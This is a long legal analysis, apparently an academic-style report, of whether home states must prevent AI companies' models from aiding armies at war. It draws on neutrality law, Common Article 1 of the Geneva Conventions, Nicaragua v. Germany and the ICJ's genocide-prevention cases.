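The tribunal voted four to one to award the United States $15.5 million in gold. It refused to add the American navy's costs of chasing the cruisers or shipowners' possible future earnings.

Britain won part of its case over the Shenandoah, which left London as a merchant vessel, the Sea King, and which the Confederates turned into a cruiser near Madeira. The arbitrators found unanimously that Britain had shown due diligence up to that point. By three votes to two, they held it responsible only for what the ship did after a stay in Melbourne, where the authorities had negligently let it take on extra men. The award cites only "all the facts" as its reason for clearing Britain over the departure from London. The arbitrators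 may have thought that nothing had alerted the officials there, or that it mattered that nobody had adapted the ship for war in Britain. Either explanation would help the home state of a general-purpose model that a foreign army converts after delivery.

The ruling was unpopular in Parliament. In March 1873, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record, the Conservative politician Gathorne Hardy moved that Britain distance itself from the tribunal's reading of the rules. He called the resulting obligations "oppressive and impracticable" and unknown to earlier international law. But states kept the core of the rule on ships and wrote it into a general treaty in 1907.

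### Free trade in rifles

Britain and the United States did not intend the three rules to cover ordinary arms sales. The ban on using neutral ports to renew "military supplies or arms" could have applied to any commercial arms shipment, and in June 1871 a member of Parliament asked the prime minister, William Gladstone, whether it did. Gladstone replied, as Hansard records, that the rule concerned supplies for ships engaged in the war, and not arms that merchants exported in the ordinary course of commerce. He had assurances that President Grant read it the same way.

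The Hague Conventions of 1907 made the distinction explicit. Under Article 6 of Convention XIII, *Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War*, a neutral state may not supply a belligerent with warships, ammunition or war material of any kind, "directly or indirectly". Under Article 7, it need not prevent the export of arms or anything else useful to an army or fleet. Article 8 keeps the Alabama rule. A neutral government must use the means at its disposal to prevent the fitting out or arming of a ship that it has reason to believe will take part in hostilities. It must be equally vigilant in preventing the departure of any such ship that was adapted for war, wholly or partly, within its jurisdiction.

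For land warfare, *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907) repeats the rule on private exports, also as Article 7. Under Article 8, a neutral state likewise need not stop belligerents from using telegraph or telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether the state or a private company owns them. Article 9 requires the state to apply any restrictions it does impose on exports or communications impartially to both sides.

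The restrictive argument is based on these articles. Under them, a neutral government need not stop its merchants from selling rifles and shells to an army at war. It would be odd if that government had to stop the export of a general-purpose model, which, unlike a rifle, is not made to shoot people. The argument doesn't depend on the comparison with weapons either, because Article 7 extends to "anything which can be of use to an army or a fleet", which plainly includes transcription software. The drafters were also aware of the danger of private manufacture. They had the Alabama in mind and made an exception only for ships.

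### What the restrictive argument leaves open

This argument is sound as a reading of neutrality law, but much less convincing as proof that a home state has no duty at all. A neutral state is "not called upon" to prevent private exports, which means only that neutrality law does not require it to prevent them. The Conventions give merchants no right to export that other states would have to respect, and a later treaty can add a duty without contradicting them.

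Neutrality law protects each belligerent against outside help for its enemy, whether or not the enemy fights lawfully. A neutral state that let a ship like the Alabama sail would be in breach even if the ship then obeyed every rule of naval warfare. But the state would not breach neutrality if its merchants sold shells to an army that used them on a hospital. In 1907 states were deciding how far neutral governments had to police trade for the benefit of the warring parties, so Article 7 is weak evidence of what anyone owed to civilians under bombardment.

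### Whether a licence makes the export public

Governments now control exports far more closely than they did in 1907. Most weapons exports need a licence, so an official has approved the sale. Some lawyers conclude that such an export is no longer purely private and that the state has supplied the weapon "indirectly", contrary to Article 6.

Tang (2026), in *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective*, defends a version of this view. She argues that to supply something is to make it available, and that a government can do this through a company by facilitating or even just approving the sale. On her reading, Article 7 excuses a state that leaves private trade alone, but not one that takes an active part in the supply. She notes that Austria, Ireland and Malta, citing neutrality, abstained when the European Union voted to finance weapons for Ukraine, although none of the three would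 have sent weapons itself. Yet she accepts that export licensing does not necessarily show partiality, since governments often license exports to meet other obligations.

A licence alone probably does not amount to supply by the state. If it did, a government that reviewed its arms exports and refused the worst would breach neutrality by licensing the rest, while a government that reviewed nothing would not. The abstentions over Ukraine concerned public money, which goes well beyond permission. The position changes when officials arrange the sale, pay for it or urge the company to make it.

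Tang's own example is of this stronger kind. Microsoft warned Ukraine about destructive Russian software and continued to pass on intelligence about cyberattacks, with the US government's endorsement and coordination. Tang concludes that the United States probably violated neutrality law, although it could probably justify the help as a lawful response to Russia's aggression. The same reasoning would apply to a government that brokered a company's supply of a model to an army at war, if the model counted as war material. Tang's test for war material is the item's effect on the fighting, and she mentions AI tools for drone targeting and battlefield analysis as examples of what may help a belligerent. Biller and Schmitt, whom she disputes, compare even malicious code to a communication and deny that it is war material. An open-weight release that needs no licence is the hardest case for Tang's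 argument, because no official has approved it.

Switzerland's recent practice shows how a state committed to neutrality restricts exports to countries at war. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, the Swiss Federal Council announced in *Iran conflict* (2026) that Switzerland could not authorise new exports of war materiel to the United States for the duration of the conflict. Existing licences remained valid because the government judged the goods irrelevant to the war. It did not ban exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but a group of experts was to review them regularly. Switzerland had been more permissive during the Iraq war of 2003. *Switzerland Tightens Export Controls on Defence-Related Goods in Light of Iran Conflict* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Walder Wyss, reports that private companies could then keep exporting war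 materiel to the states involved if the goods had no direct link to military operations and the volume stayed within the average of the previous three years.

Switzerland has tightened its War Materiel Act, which now rules out export licences for states involved in an armed conflict. Refusals under the Act are weak evidence of a customary duty to stop private exports, because a state that follows its own statute does not show by doing so that it believes international law requires this. The practice is also less relevant to general-purpose models than to targeting systems. The Swiss definition of war materiel covers only equipment that was specifically designed or modified for combat and generally has no civilian use. Llama as Meta published it is plainly outside that definition, though a version that a company had rebuilt to select targets might fall within it.

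### Does neutrality law still apply?

Under Article 20, Convention V applies only between its parties, and only if every belligerent is a party. In many modern wars, its rules therefore bind states only as custom, if at all. Whether they still bind states has been disputed since 1945, when the UN Charter outlawed aggressive war. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that states no longer owe an aggressor impartiality and may arm its victim. Others think each state may now choose whether to be neutral. Tang replies that every state outside an international war starts with the duties of a neutral, and that those who say the law has changed must prove it.

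The arming of Ukraine did not settle the matter, because the governments involved said little about the law. *Neutral Arms Transfers and the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (Clancy, 2023) observes that scholars have had to supply the legal justifications that governments did not explicitly give. As a result, there is little evidence of customary law to support either side.

Neither outcome of this dispute would create a duty to prevent private exports of models. If neutrality law survives intact, Article 7 still applies, and the home state need not stop the company. If neutrality law has lapsed, the home state can no longer rely on Article 7, but a claimant can no longer rely on the Alabama rule either.

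Neutrality law also applies to few of the documented cases. Tang and several of the scholars she cites think it covers only wars between states. Israel's war in Gaza began as a fight with Hamas, an armed group, and lawyers disagree about how to classify it. In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States was itself a belligerent, so it had no duty as a neutral to stop its companies from supplying Israel. The ChatBIT researchers worked for a military that was not at war.

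### Ship, rifle or cable

Where neutrality law does apply, the outcome depends on which of the drafters' categories a model most resembles.

The Alabama case shows that a product can engage a neutral state's duty even if it cannot hurt anyone when it leaves, so a state cannot rely on the defence that a model is only software. But the duty depended on what the builder had made and what the government had reason to believe about its purpose. Laird built the Alabama as a warship but left out the guns, and a company is in a similar position if it fine-tunes a model for a belligerent's targeting staff after its government has received credible warnings. Meta's release of Llama 2 is closer to the sailing of the Sea King, because the Chinese researchers adapted the model for military use themselves, abroad. Even the fine-tuning case is only an analogy, since Article 8 of Convention XIII refers to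 vessels and Article 7 leaves other exports free. A court would need a reason to treat software as an exception to that freedom, since the drafters did not make one for artillery.

Downloaded weights are more like an exported rifle. Once the recipient has them, the maker has no further part in their use, and neutrality law leaves the home state free to allow or forbid the export. The comparison is imperfect because a rifle maker can refuse the next order, whereas anyone who holds the weights can copy them without limit. That difference may justify a new rule, but existing neutrality law does not require a state to prevent an open-weight release.

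Hosted access most resembles the telegraph, because the military exchanges messages over a private company's equipment. If Article 8 of Convention V applies, neither the home state nor a neutral host state has to interfere. The comparison is imperfect because a cable company delivers the message it was given, while a model produces a new one, such as a translation or a summary of a hundred intercepted calls. Tang makes a similar point about Microsoft's warnings to Ukraine, which came from expert analysis and were worth much more than raw data.

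The Convention also limits the freedom to use communications. Belligerents may not set up equipment on neutral territory to communicate with their forces, or use equipment they installed there before the war for purely military purposes and never opened to the public. The neutral state must not allow either. These rules permit an army to rent space on a commercial cloud open to everyone. A closed data centre that a belligerent had built for its own forces in a neutral country would be much harder to justify, at least if it carried military communications. The published evidence on Israeli data in the Netherlands concerns ordinary Microsoft storage, which is closer to the permitted case.

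If hosted access is a kind of cable, the home state could not simply order a provider to cut off the side it disliked. Article 9 requires a neutral government to apply its restrictions to both belligerents and see that companies owning cables or wireless equipment do the same. Bothe, a German international lawyer whom Tang quotes, allows different treatment where the particular problem of the conflict justifies it. A government could therefore probably bar access for any belligerent against which investigators had found a pattern of unlawful attacks, even if only one side met that description at the time.

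## The duty to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions

The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which practically every state has joined, protect people, whereas neutrality law protects warring states from outsiders who help their enemies. All four conventions open with the same sentence, known as Common Article 1, in which states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect for the present Convention in all circumstances". Respecting a treaty means obeying it, but lawyers disagree about what "ensure respect" adds, and whether it obliges a state at peace to do anything about the conduct of another state at war.

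### One sentence, four readings

The duty's internal dimension concerns people under the state's own jurisdiction, including soldiers and civilians. The external dimension, which some governments and scholars reject, would concern the conduct of other states and of armed groups abroad. Either dimension can include a negative duty not to contribute to violations and a positive duty to take steps to prevent or end them.

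The Israeli military's use of OpenAI's models illustrates how the four possible duties differ. An internal negative duty would forbid the US government from encouraging Americans to break the Conventions. An internal positive duty would require it to prevent and punish breaches by Americans, including the staff of OpenAI and Microsoft. An external negative duty would forbid it from encouraging or assisting breaches by Israel. An external positive duty would go furthest, requiring it to use its influence with Israel to prevent or stop such breaches.

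The words "the present Convention" cause a further difficulty, because the four Conventions mostly protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands, while the detailed rules on attacks are in the First Additional Protocol. The military lawyers Schmitt and Watts (2020) point out in *Common Article 1 and the Duty to “Ensure Respect”* that the Protocol repeats the duty with "this Protocol" in place of "this Convention". China, unlike the United States, has joined the Protocol, so someone who blamed China for an unlawful air strike that Qwen had helped to prepare could cite it. A similar claim against the United States over an OpenAI model would probably have to rely on a customary duty to ensure respect for IHL as a whole.

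### A company that attacks no one

Hardly anyone denies that the duty has an internal dimension. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Conventions and publishes commentaries on them, describes "a general duty of due diligence to prevent and repress breaches" by private persons under a state's authority. How much care a state owes depends on how foreseeable and grave the violations are, what the state knows, its means and its influence over the people concerned. Zangeneh (2024), in *The ICJ’s Insufficient Engagement with Germany’s Interpretation of the External Dimension*, quotes these passages to support a broad duty concerning other states, but they concern private persons whom the state can govern.

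An AI company is a private person in this sense, but it has usually not breached IHL. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to those who plan, decide on or carry out attacks, and a company that sells a transcription service does none of these. IHL does not forbid civilians to make or sell things that are useful to an army. If an Israeli officer orders an unlawful strike after reading a machine-made transcript, Israel has failed to respect IHL, and the company has at most contributed to that failure.

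Company engineers who work inside a military's operations and help choose targets could commit war crimes themselves, as could people who knowingly supply the means for one. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's Iraq thiodiglycol, which Iraq used to make mustard gas. Because thiodiglycol also has peaceful uses, in inks and textiles, the case depended largely on what he knew about Iraq's purpose in buying it.

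On a strict internal reading, a home state must have laws against such complicity and enforce them. This duty covers extreme cases, such as an AI company executive who customises a model for a unit known to be massacring villagers. It does not cover the documented cases, because nobody has shown that staff at OpenAI or Microsoft knew of a particular unlawful attack and helped with it, and Meta didn't know who was downloading Llama.

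### Roscini's argument for regulating technology companies

Marco Roscini, who teaches international law at the University of Westminster, gives the internal duty a much wider scope in *Military AI and Common Article 1*, a July 2026 post on the blog Opinio Juris. He reasons that many of the choices that determine whether an army can use an AI system lawfully are made long before any attack, when designers select the training data and officials decide what to test and buy. States that wait until a violation has occurred have missed most of their chances to prevent it.

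Roscini treats "ensure respect" as a due diligence duty that applies throughout a system's life. The state's own forces must train their personnel in what the system can and can't do, and must keep reviewing its legality, because updates, retraining or a new environment can change how it behaves. The duty also extends to technology companies on the state's territory or under its jurisdiction. States should require developers of military AI to assess their products against IHL, design them for compliance, and look for foreseeable problems such as inaccurate training data, bias and vulnerability to cyberattack. Procurement contracts should require testing, legal review and monitoring after deployment. Developers should have to tell military users when a system is unreliable, since operators tend to trust a machine's recommendation over their own judgement. Before a state authorises a company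 to export an AI system or related technology, it must assess whether there is a "foreseeable risk" that someone will use it to violate IHL.

This argument has the advantage of placing the duty where a government has power. The US government cannot command Israeli officers, but it can legislate for companies in California and Washington state. The argument also fits the due diligence cases on private operators, such as Pulp Mills.

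Roscini's argument is weakest where it moves from preventing breaches to preventing contributions to them. He writes that states must ensure that technology companies "do not contribute" to violations. A sceptic could accept that states must stop private persons from violating the Conventions, but deny that they must also stop them from selling things to a foreign state that might do so. Once the internal duty covers such sales, it has much the same effect as an external one, because an official who reviews the sale has to judge how the foreign army fights. Roscini takes no position on whether the external dimension exists, but his section on companies depends on the home state having to consider what happens abroad. People who reject the external dimension are unlikely to accept that without a separate argument.

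The measures also suit military systems better than general-purpose models. Meta did not design Llama for war, so a design-stage review of its compliance with the principle of distinction would have had little to examine. Procurement rules help only when the home state's own forces or agencies are buying. For sales to a foreign military, the main safeguard would be the risk assessment before export, which Roscini describes as a step before the state authorises a transfer. A state that does not require authorisation for publishing weights would first have to introduce that requirement. Roscini's reading of Common Article 1 is reasonable, but the post gives no example of a state that has regulated a model maker because it believed the Article required it to.

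### The case for a duty over other states

Those who support an external dimension rely heavily on the ICJ, beginning with its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. The American intelligence services had produced a manual for the contras whose recommendations included "neutralising" selected judges and officials. The Court held that the United States must not encourage people fighting in Nicaragua to violate Common Article 3, which sets minimum rules for civil wars, and that it had broken this duty by distributing the manual. The Court based the duty on both Common Article 1 and general principles of humanitarian law. The second basis is important for states outside the Additional Protocol.

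Lawyers disagree about what the judgment requires. Adil Haque, in Just Security's *Nicaragua v. Germany* (2025), reads it as requiring states to ensure that persons and groups fighting abroad respect the Conventions. Anne Peters, who represented Germany before the ICJ in 2024, finds in it "one specific external obligation", not to encourage violations, in her published pleading, *Lack of plausibility* (2024). Peters's reading is stronger, because the United States had armed, trained and paid the contras, and the Court condemned that support under the rules on force and intervention, not as a failure to ensure respect. A government that merely allows a company to sell a model has not encouraged anyone to violate the Conventions.

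The Court went further in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. It said that every party to the Fourth Geneva Convention, whether or not it was a party to the conflict, had an obligation to ensure compliance with the Convention's requirements. It repeated the point in its July 2024 opinion on the Israeli occupation. The Court gave little reasoning for this broad statement in the Wall opinion, and Judge Pieter Kooijmans objected that it had not stated the ground for its conclusion. Neither opinion lists the measures that a distant state must take.

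According to the ICRC's 2016 commentary on the First Convention, the external duty has a negative and a positive side. States must not encourage or assist violations, and they must do what they reasonably can to prevent and end them. The ICRC concludes that a state must not transfer weapons if the facts or past patterns lead it to expect that the recipient will use them to violate the Conventions. Rule 144 of the ICRC's study of customary law similarly requires states to exert their influence "to the degree possible" to stop violations.

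If this is correct, a home state must consider how a foreign army behaves as well as who it is. The ICRC's interpretation does not bind states, however. In its 2020 commentary on the Third Convention, the ICRC acknowledged disagreement about the legal nature of the positive side of the external duty, because states have never clearly defined what it requires.

### The sceptical case

Schmitt and Watts regard the external reading as an attempt to amend a treaty by reinterpreting it. They first say that the Geneva Conventions of 1929 already required states to respect them "in all circumstances", meaning even if the enemy did not and regardless of who had started the war. By their account, governments added "ensure respect" in 1949 so that the duty would cover the whole population and not only the army, and delegates from France, Norway and the United States objected to reading the new words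 broadly. The Dutch scholar Frits Kalshoven, whose study of the negotiations Schmitt and Watts call the most thorough, concluded that states have at most a moral duty to make other states respect the Conventions.

The first ICRC commentaries, written in the 1950s under Jean Pictet, support the same reading. Pictet and his colleagues wrote that when a power fails in its obligations, the others "may, and should, endeavor" to bring it back to respect for the Convention, which suggests a recommendation. Schmitt and Watts think the passage mainly reassured neutral states that such efforts would not amount to unlawful interference.

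The rest of the treaties also provides evidence, since the drafters were explicit where they wanted a state to oversee another state's conduct. A state that hands its prisoners of war to an ally, for instance, must follow up on how the ally treats them. All parties must search for people who have committed grave breaches and prosecute or extradite them. Under Article 89 of the 1977 Protocol, states undertake to act together with the United Nations when there are serious violations. That provision would have had little purpose if Article 1 already obliged each of them to act alone.

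Schmitt and Watts also argue from state practice. Almost any government can publicly condemn a violation, but most stay silent most of the time. If the external duty existed, they argue, most states would be in breach of it during most wars. Governments that speak up may be acting from policy or conscience, and their conduct counts as evidence of the law only if it comes with opinio juris, the belief that the law obliges them to act.

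The United States officially takes a similar view. In an April 2016 speech, Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that the government did not share the expansive interpretation of Common Article 1, although as a matter of policy it encouraged other states to follow the law of war. The United States, the most relevant home state for models built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, therefore denies that it owes the duty.

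The historical argument is strong, and I doubt that someone who read only the 1949 records would find the external duty in them. The argument from states' silence is less decisive. It assumes that the duty would require every government to condemn every violation, but under a due diligence duty, what a state must do depends on its influence, and a state with none might have to do almost nothing. Silence is also weak evidence against the negative duty, because a government may think it has no duty to criticize other states' conduct in war and still accept that it must not help them commit crimes.

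Schmitt and Watts go further than most other sceptics, because they think only states fighting in an international armed conflict owe the duty. On that view, the United States had to ensure respect by its own nationals while it was fighting Iran in 2026, but it would owe nothing under Common Article 1 over a model that an army used in a war the United States was not fighting. This is hard to reconcile with the 1986 judgment, which concerned a civil war. It also fits awkwardly with Pictet's commentary, under which states should use peacetime to prepare the means of enforcing the Convention.

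### Nicaragua v. Germany

The dispute has now reached the ICJ, in a case about weapons rather than software. On 1 March 2024, Nicaragua sued Germany over its support for Israel during the war in Gaza. Law for Palestine, an advocacy group that supports the claim, lists the alleged breaches in its guide *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ* (2026). They include failing to ensure respect for IHL, failing to prevent genocide, aiding unlawful acts, and violating the rules on self-determination and racial discrimination. Nicaragua asked the court for emergency orders, known as provisional measures, to stop German military aid while the case was pending.

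Germany did not argue that Common Article 1 has no external dimension. At the hearing on 9 April 2024, Peters accepted that states must not encourage violations and must exert their influence on warring parties to observe IHL, and said that Germany was constantly urging Israel to show restraint. But she denied that the Article forbids military support for a state at war, arguing that such a ban would be incompatible with every state's right to help a country that is defending itself. Even on the broadest plausible interpretation, she said, the Article could only require a proper risk assessment before an export. She also called the Article's scope contested and denied that Nicaragua, which is not a party to the war, could enforce it.

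Unusually, Germany accepted the positive duty to exert influence, which the ICRC had identified as the disputed part, while resisting the negative duty not to assist, which Nicaragua needed. A government can satisfy the positive duty by making telephone calls, while the negative duty could stop its exports. Germany's partial concession in court is still significant, because it had strong incentives to deny the external duty altogether.

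On 30 April 2024 the International Court of Justice refused the emergency orders by 15 votes to 1, with the ad hoc judge chosen by Nicaragua dissenting. The Court relied on what Germany had told it about its licensing system and about a steep fall since November 2023 in the value of the licences it was granting. It also declined to remove the case from its list. The Court then thought it "particularly important to remind all States" of their obligations on arms transfers to parties to a conflict, to avoid the risk that the arms might be used to violate the Genocide and Geneva Conventions. It added that those obligations applied to Germany.

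The reference to avoiding a *risk* helps supporters of the external duty. But as Zangeneh complains, the Court neither accepted nor rejected Germany's interpretation, and did not explain what a supplier must do about the risk. The reminder also concerned arms rather than AI models.

Nicaragua filed its full written case in July 2025. According to a press release carried by the United Nations (2025), Germany filed preliminary objections on 21 October 2025, and this suspended the proceedings on the merits. The parties argued over the objections in The Hague from 7 to 10 September 2026. A United Nations (2026) machine transcript of Nicaragua's first day records its answers to the main objections.

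Germany maintained that the two countries had no legal dispute when Nicaragua sued. Nicaragua had set out its claims a month earlier in a press release and a diplomatic note, but Germany said the note had gone to the wrong email address. Nicaragua's counsel replied that the German foreign ministry had publicly rejected the contents of the press release on 7 February 2024.

Germany also objected that many of the claims were about decades of support for Israel, while its 2008 declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction covers only disputes about situations or facts after 30 April of that year. Nicaragua answered that it was challenging specific export licences and other later conduct, and that the earlier history was background. This objection threatens the claim about ensuring respect more than the genocide claim, because the Geneva Conventions, unlike the Genocide Convention, have no clause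 giving the Court jurisdiction, so Nicaragua needs the declaration. Germany separately argued that Nicaragua had skipped the preliminary steps that the convention on racial discrimination requires.

The objection with the widest consequences comes from the Monetary Gold case of 1954. The Court refused to decide Italy's claim to gold that had belonged to Albania's national bank, because it would first have had to rule that Albania, which was absent, had wronged Italy. Germany argues that Israel is in Albania's position. In a 2024 pleading on the website of the German Federal Foreign Office, Germany's counsel said the rule reflects the principle that a state must consent to being judged. Germany asked how it could have failed to ensure Israel's respect for the law unless Israel had failed to respect it. Julia Sebutinde, then the Court's vice-president, agreed in her separate opinion of 2024.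 Völkerrechtsblog's *Nicaragua’s Suit Against Germany May Be Good as Gold* quotes her conclusion that the problem was "fatal" to Nicaragua's primary case.

Nicaragua's counsel, Alain Pellet, replied that the case was about Germany's conduct alone. He argued that a serious risk of violations is enough to trigger the duty, so the Court need not find Israel responsible for anything. He added that the Court and other international bodies had in any case already made the necessary findings about Israel. Haque offers another solution. Because individuals commit war crimes, the judges could find that Germany had failed to restrain certain Israeli officials without holding Israel responsible as a state.

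Pellet's argument is attractive for preventive duties, but it conflicts with the Court's 2007 ruling that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. Whether the same holds for "ensure respect" is unsettled. Haque's distinction is logically neat and works best for crimes. It is harder to apply to a breach of the rule on precautions that is not a crime, because the judges would in effect be reviewing how the Israeli military plans its attacks.

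If the case goes ahead, Germany can no longer rely on the fall in export licences that helped it at the start, in 2024. Germany suspended some licences between August and November 2025 and then resumed them. By Nicaragua's count, Germany has approved more than €1.5 billion in military exports to Israel since 7 October 2023, including €735.8 million between April and June 2026. Much of the €735.8 million seems to relate to a submarine, which is weak evidence about ground attacks in Gaza. The engines and transmissions for Israeli tanks that Nicaragua's counsel also listed are more relevant.

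Nicaragua also complains that German companies helped to develop, install and operate surveillance systems used on Palestinians, and Law for Palestine lists Germany's obligations over corporations under its jurisdiction among the issues in the case. A judgment on that claim could be more relevant to the makers of AI models than any ruling on submarines.

The Court may never reach the merits of *Nicaragua v. Germany*. McIntyre (2026), in *Schrödinger’s Breach*, describes the procedural questions as "particularly knotty". Van den Berg (2026), in *Germany asks UN top court to throw out Israel arms export case*, reported that a ruling on jurisdiction was expected before the end of 2026, while GPIL's *Nicaragua v. Germany*, a commentary from the University of Bonn, predicted the first half of 2027. The Court had announced no ruling by early December 2026. If the Court accepts the Monetary Gold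 objection, it will be difficult to sue any home state there for failing to restrain a user state that refuses to take part in the case. If it rejects the objection, a final judgment is still years away. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so a similar suit over GPT or Qwen would also need another basis for jurisdiction.

### What each reading would cover

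Even if the external duty exists, its negative side forbids only the *state* to contribute to a violation. This covers a licence or a contract that officials arranged, but not a purely private sale by an AI company. If the company needs no permission to sell, the government would have to intervene only under a positive duty or Roscini's wide version of the internal duty.

| Route | Internal duty | External negative duty | External positive duty |
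|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Strictly read, only staff who knowingly help in a crime; for Roscini, the sale too | A licensed or state-arranged supply, but not an unlicensed private sale | Pressure on the user state, and perhaps an order to the provider to restrict access |
| Open-weight release | For Roscini, rules and a risk assessment before publication | Little, unless the state funded or approved the release | Afterwards, mostly diplomatic pressure |
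| Distillation | For Roscini, perhaps rules on checking customers and detecting mass extraction | Very little, since the state did not supply the student model | Diplomatic pressure, if the state ever learns of the system |

Hosted access is the only supply route on which every reading of the duty can apply throughout a war. Microsoft's partial cut-off of the Israeli defence ministry in September 2025 shows that intervention was technically possible. Whether the United States had a duty to order it is a separate legal question, and on the American view of Common Article 1 it had none.

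### Foreseeable risk and an item with countless uses

If a home state applies Roscini's test to a model, the foreseeable risk will depend heavily on what the state chooses to assess. Among all the people who will ever use a popular open-weight model, somebody will almost certainly misuse it in a war. If that were enough, the state would have to stop every release. If officials instead assessed a single request to translate a phone call, they could foresee practically nothing and would have no reason to stop anything.

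Germany's pleading suggests judging each item separately. Peters told the Court that for "a batch of helmets or training ammunition", there may be no risk at all. That approach works for helmets because a helmet does the same thing for every user. A general-purpose model, however, can write a ministry's press releases and also sort intercepted calls for a targeting unit, and an official cannot learn which use the customer intends by examining the model. The item-by-item test would therefore treat nearly all general-purpose models like helmets, including the ones that help to prepare strikes.

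A workable test has to consider both the recipient and the task. The ICRC's approach to weapons, which considers past patterns of conduct, is a better starting point. For hosted access, a government could ask which unit is buying, what part the model will play in choosing targets, who checks its output, and whether investigators have found repeated unlawful attacks by the same forces, though some of this information would be hard to get. It could then allow use for payroll and logistics but restrict the translation of intercepted calls, or require human review of every translation. It could also revisit its decision when new evidence appears, such as the Associated Press investigation published in February 2025.

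When a model's weights are released openly, officials have no specific recipient to examine at the time of publication. An official who reviewed Llama 2 in 2023 could have foreseen that some foreign army would adapt it, and might well have named China's, but an unlawful attack would have been harder to foresee. The official could still have asked how much the release added to what armies could already download. With distillation, the official would have to predict that a customer was using its questions to train a second model, that a military would adopt that model, and that the military would use it unlawfully.

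## Duties to prevent genocide and protect life abroad

The Genocide Convention of 1948 covers far fewer attacks than the Geneva Conventions, but its requirements for outside states are clearer, because the ICJ has held a state responsible for failing to prevent a massacre in a neighbouring country. Human rights treaties cover many more attacks, but it is unclear whether a state owes anything under them to people abroad whom it does not control.

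### Serbia and the Srebrenica massacre

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice classed this as genocide, which means killing, or certain other acts, with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The court held by twelve votes to three that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide under Article I of the Genocide Convention, although it did not attribute the massacre to Serbia or find Serbia complicit.

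Article I contains no territorial limit, and the Court did not read one into it. The Court asked how far a state can influence people who are committing genocide or are likely to. That influence depends on the state's distance from the events, and on the political links and "links of all other kinds" between its authorities and the main actors. A state with more influence has to do more, but only by lawful means.

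The duty begins when a state learns, or "should normally have learned", of a serious risk of genocide. In a claim over an AI model, a government therefore cannot plead ignorance if it had good reason to look, a point that the Corfu Channel judgment left unclear. From then on, the state must use the means reasonably available to it, and it breaches the duty if it manifestly fails to take measures that might have helped. It cannot defend itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. The United States therefore could not excuse inaction over an OpenAI model by arguing that the army concerned would have switched to Qwen.

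Serbia had exceptional influence over the Bosnian Serbs, having financed them and paid the salaries of some of their officers. According to Law Times, nothing showed that the Serbian authorities could clearly have foreseen the massacre, but the deep-seated hatred between Bosnian Serbs and Muslims should have alerted them to the possibility. Serbia could not show that it had tried to restrain anyone. It still paid no compensation, because there was no proof that its efforts would have averted the killings. A state can therefore breach the duty even if its efforts would have been futile, but that futility can defeat a claim for compensation. If a company supplied one of several interchangeable models, its home state could probably avoid paying compensation for the same reason.

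The Court also held that a state breaches the duty only if genocide occurs, relying on the International Law Commission's rule that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event happens. Longobardo questions this part of the judgment in *Is the Duty to Prevent Genocide an Obligation of Result*. It does seem odd, because a state that owes only an effort could logically be in breach as soon as it fails to make one. Under this rule, a claim against a home state could also face the Monetary Gold objection that Germany raised against Nicaragua, because the judges would first have to find that somebody, probably the absent user state, had committed genocide.

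### The Gambia v. Myanmar

On 19 November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the ICJ found for the first time that a state had itself committed genocide. By nine votes to six, it held that Myanmar's forces had intended to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, during their "clearance operations" of 2017. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, the judges found by the same margin that Myanmar had breached its duty to prevent genocide, because it had done nothing to hold back civilians who joined the attacks. *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD* (Amos, 2026) reports that the judges also found Myanmar knew, or should have known, of a serious risk.

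Those civilians were in Myanmar, beside its own soldiers, so the Court did not have to decide how much a distant supplier owes. But the case may have changed the rule on timing. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads the Court as recognising that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. If so, a home state that let a company keep serving an army on the verge of genocide could be in breach even if the genocide never happened. The result did not depend on this point, however, because the judges had already found genocide. Until the Court has to decide the point, a government's lawyers can still cite the 2007 rule.

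The judges disagreed mostly about evidence. The Court will infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct only if that intent is the only reasonable explanation. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic observes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that the majority kept this test but was more flexible than in the past about what satisfies it. In the Bosnian case the judges could rely on a criminal tribunal's verdicts, while here they worked mainly from UN investigators' reports. The six dissenters thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were also reasonable explanations. Cohen and Shany warn in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

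For a home state, the more flexible approach increases the chance that a court will find genocide and then examine what suppliers did about it. It doesn't change when the duty begins, because that depends on a serious risk of genocide, which is much easier to establish than genocidal intent. UN investigators published their main findings on Myanmar in 2018, eight years before the judgment, and any government could read them.

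The war in Gaza is the next test. In Justice in Conflict's *What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (2026), the law scholar Mark Kersten argues that a serious risk of genocide has been obvious there for years and that the Convention obliges all states to act on such a risk. In January 2024 the Court ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts, and in September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide. Israel denies this, and the Court has not decided South Africa's case against it. In *After Myanmar*, Mann (2026) thinks the new judgment considerably strengthens South Africa's legal case but may make the judges more cautious for political reasons.

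### Whether control over a company counts as influence

The ICJ has never had to decide whether a state can influence a foreign army, in the sense of the 2007 judgment, through a company that supplies it. The judgment's phrase "links of all other kinds" is broad, and much of Serbia's influence came from what it supplied. If an army depends on an American model to sort its intercepted calls, the threat of cutting off access gives Washington some leverage. Because the company is under American jurisdiction, the government could also carry out that threat lawfully, which is not true of every form of pressure on a foreign army.

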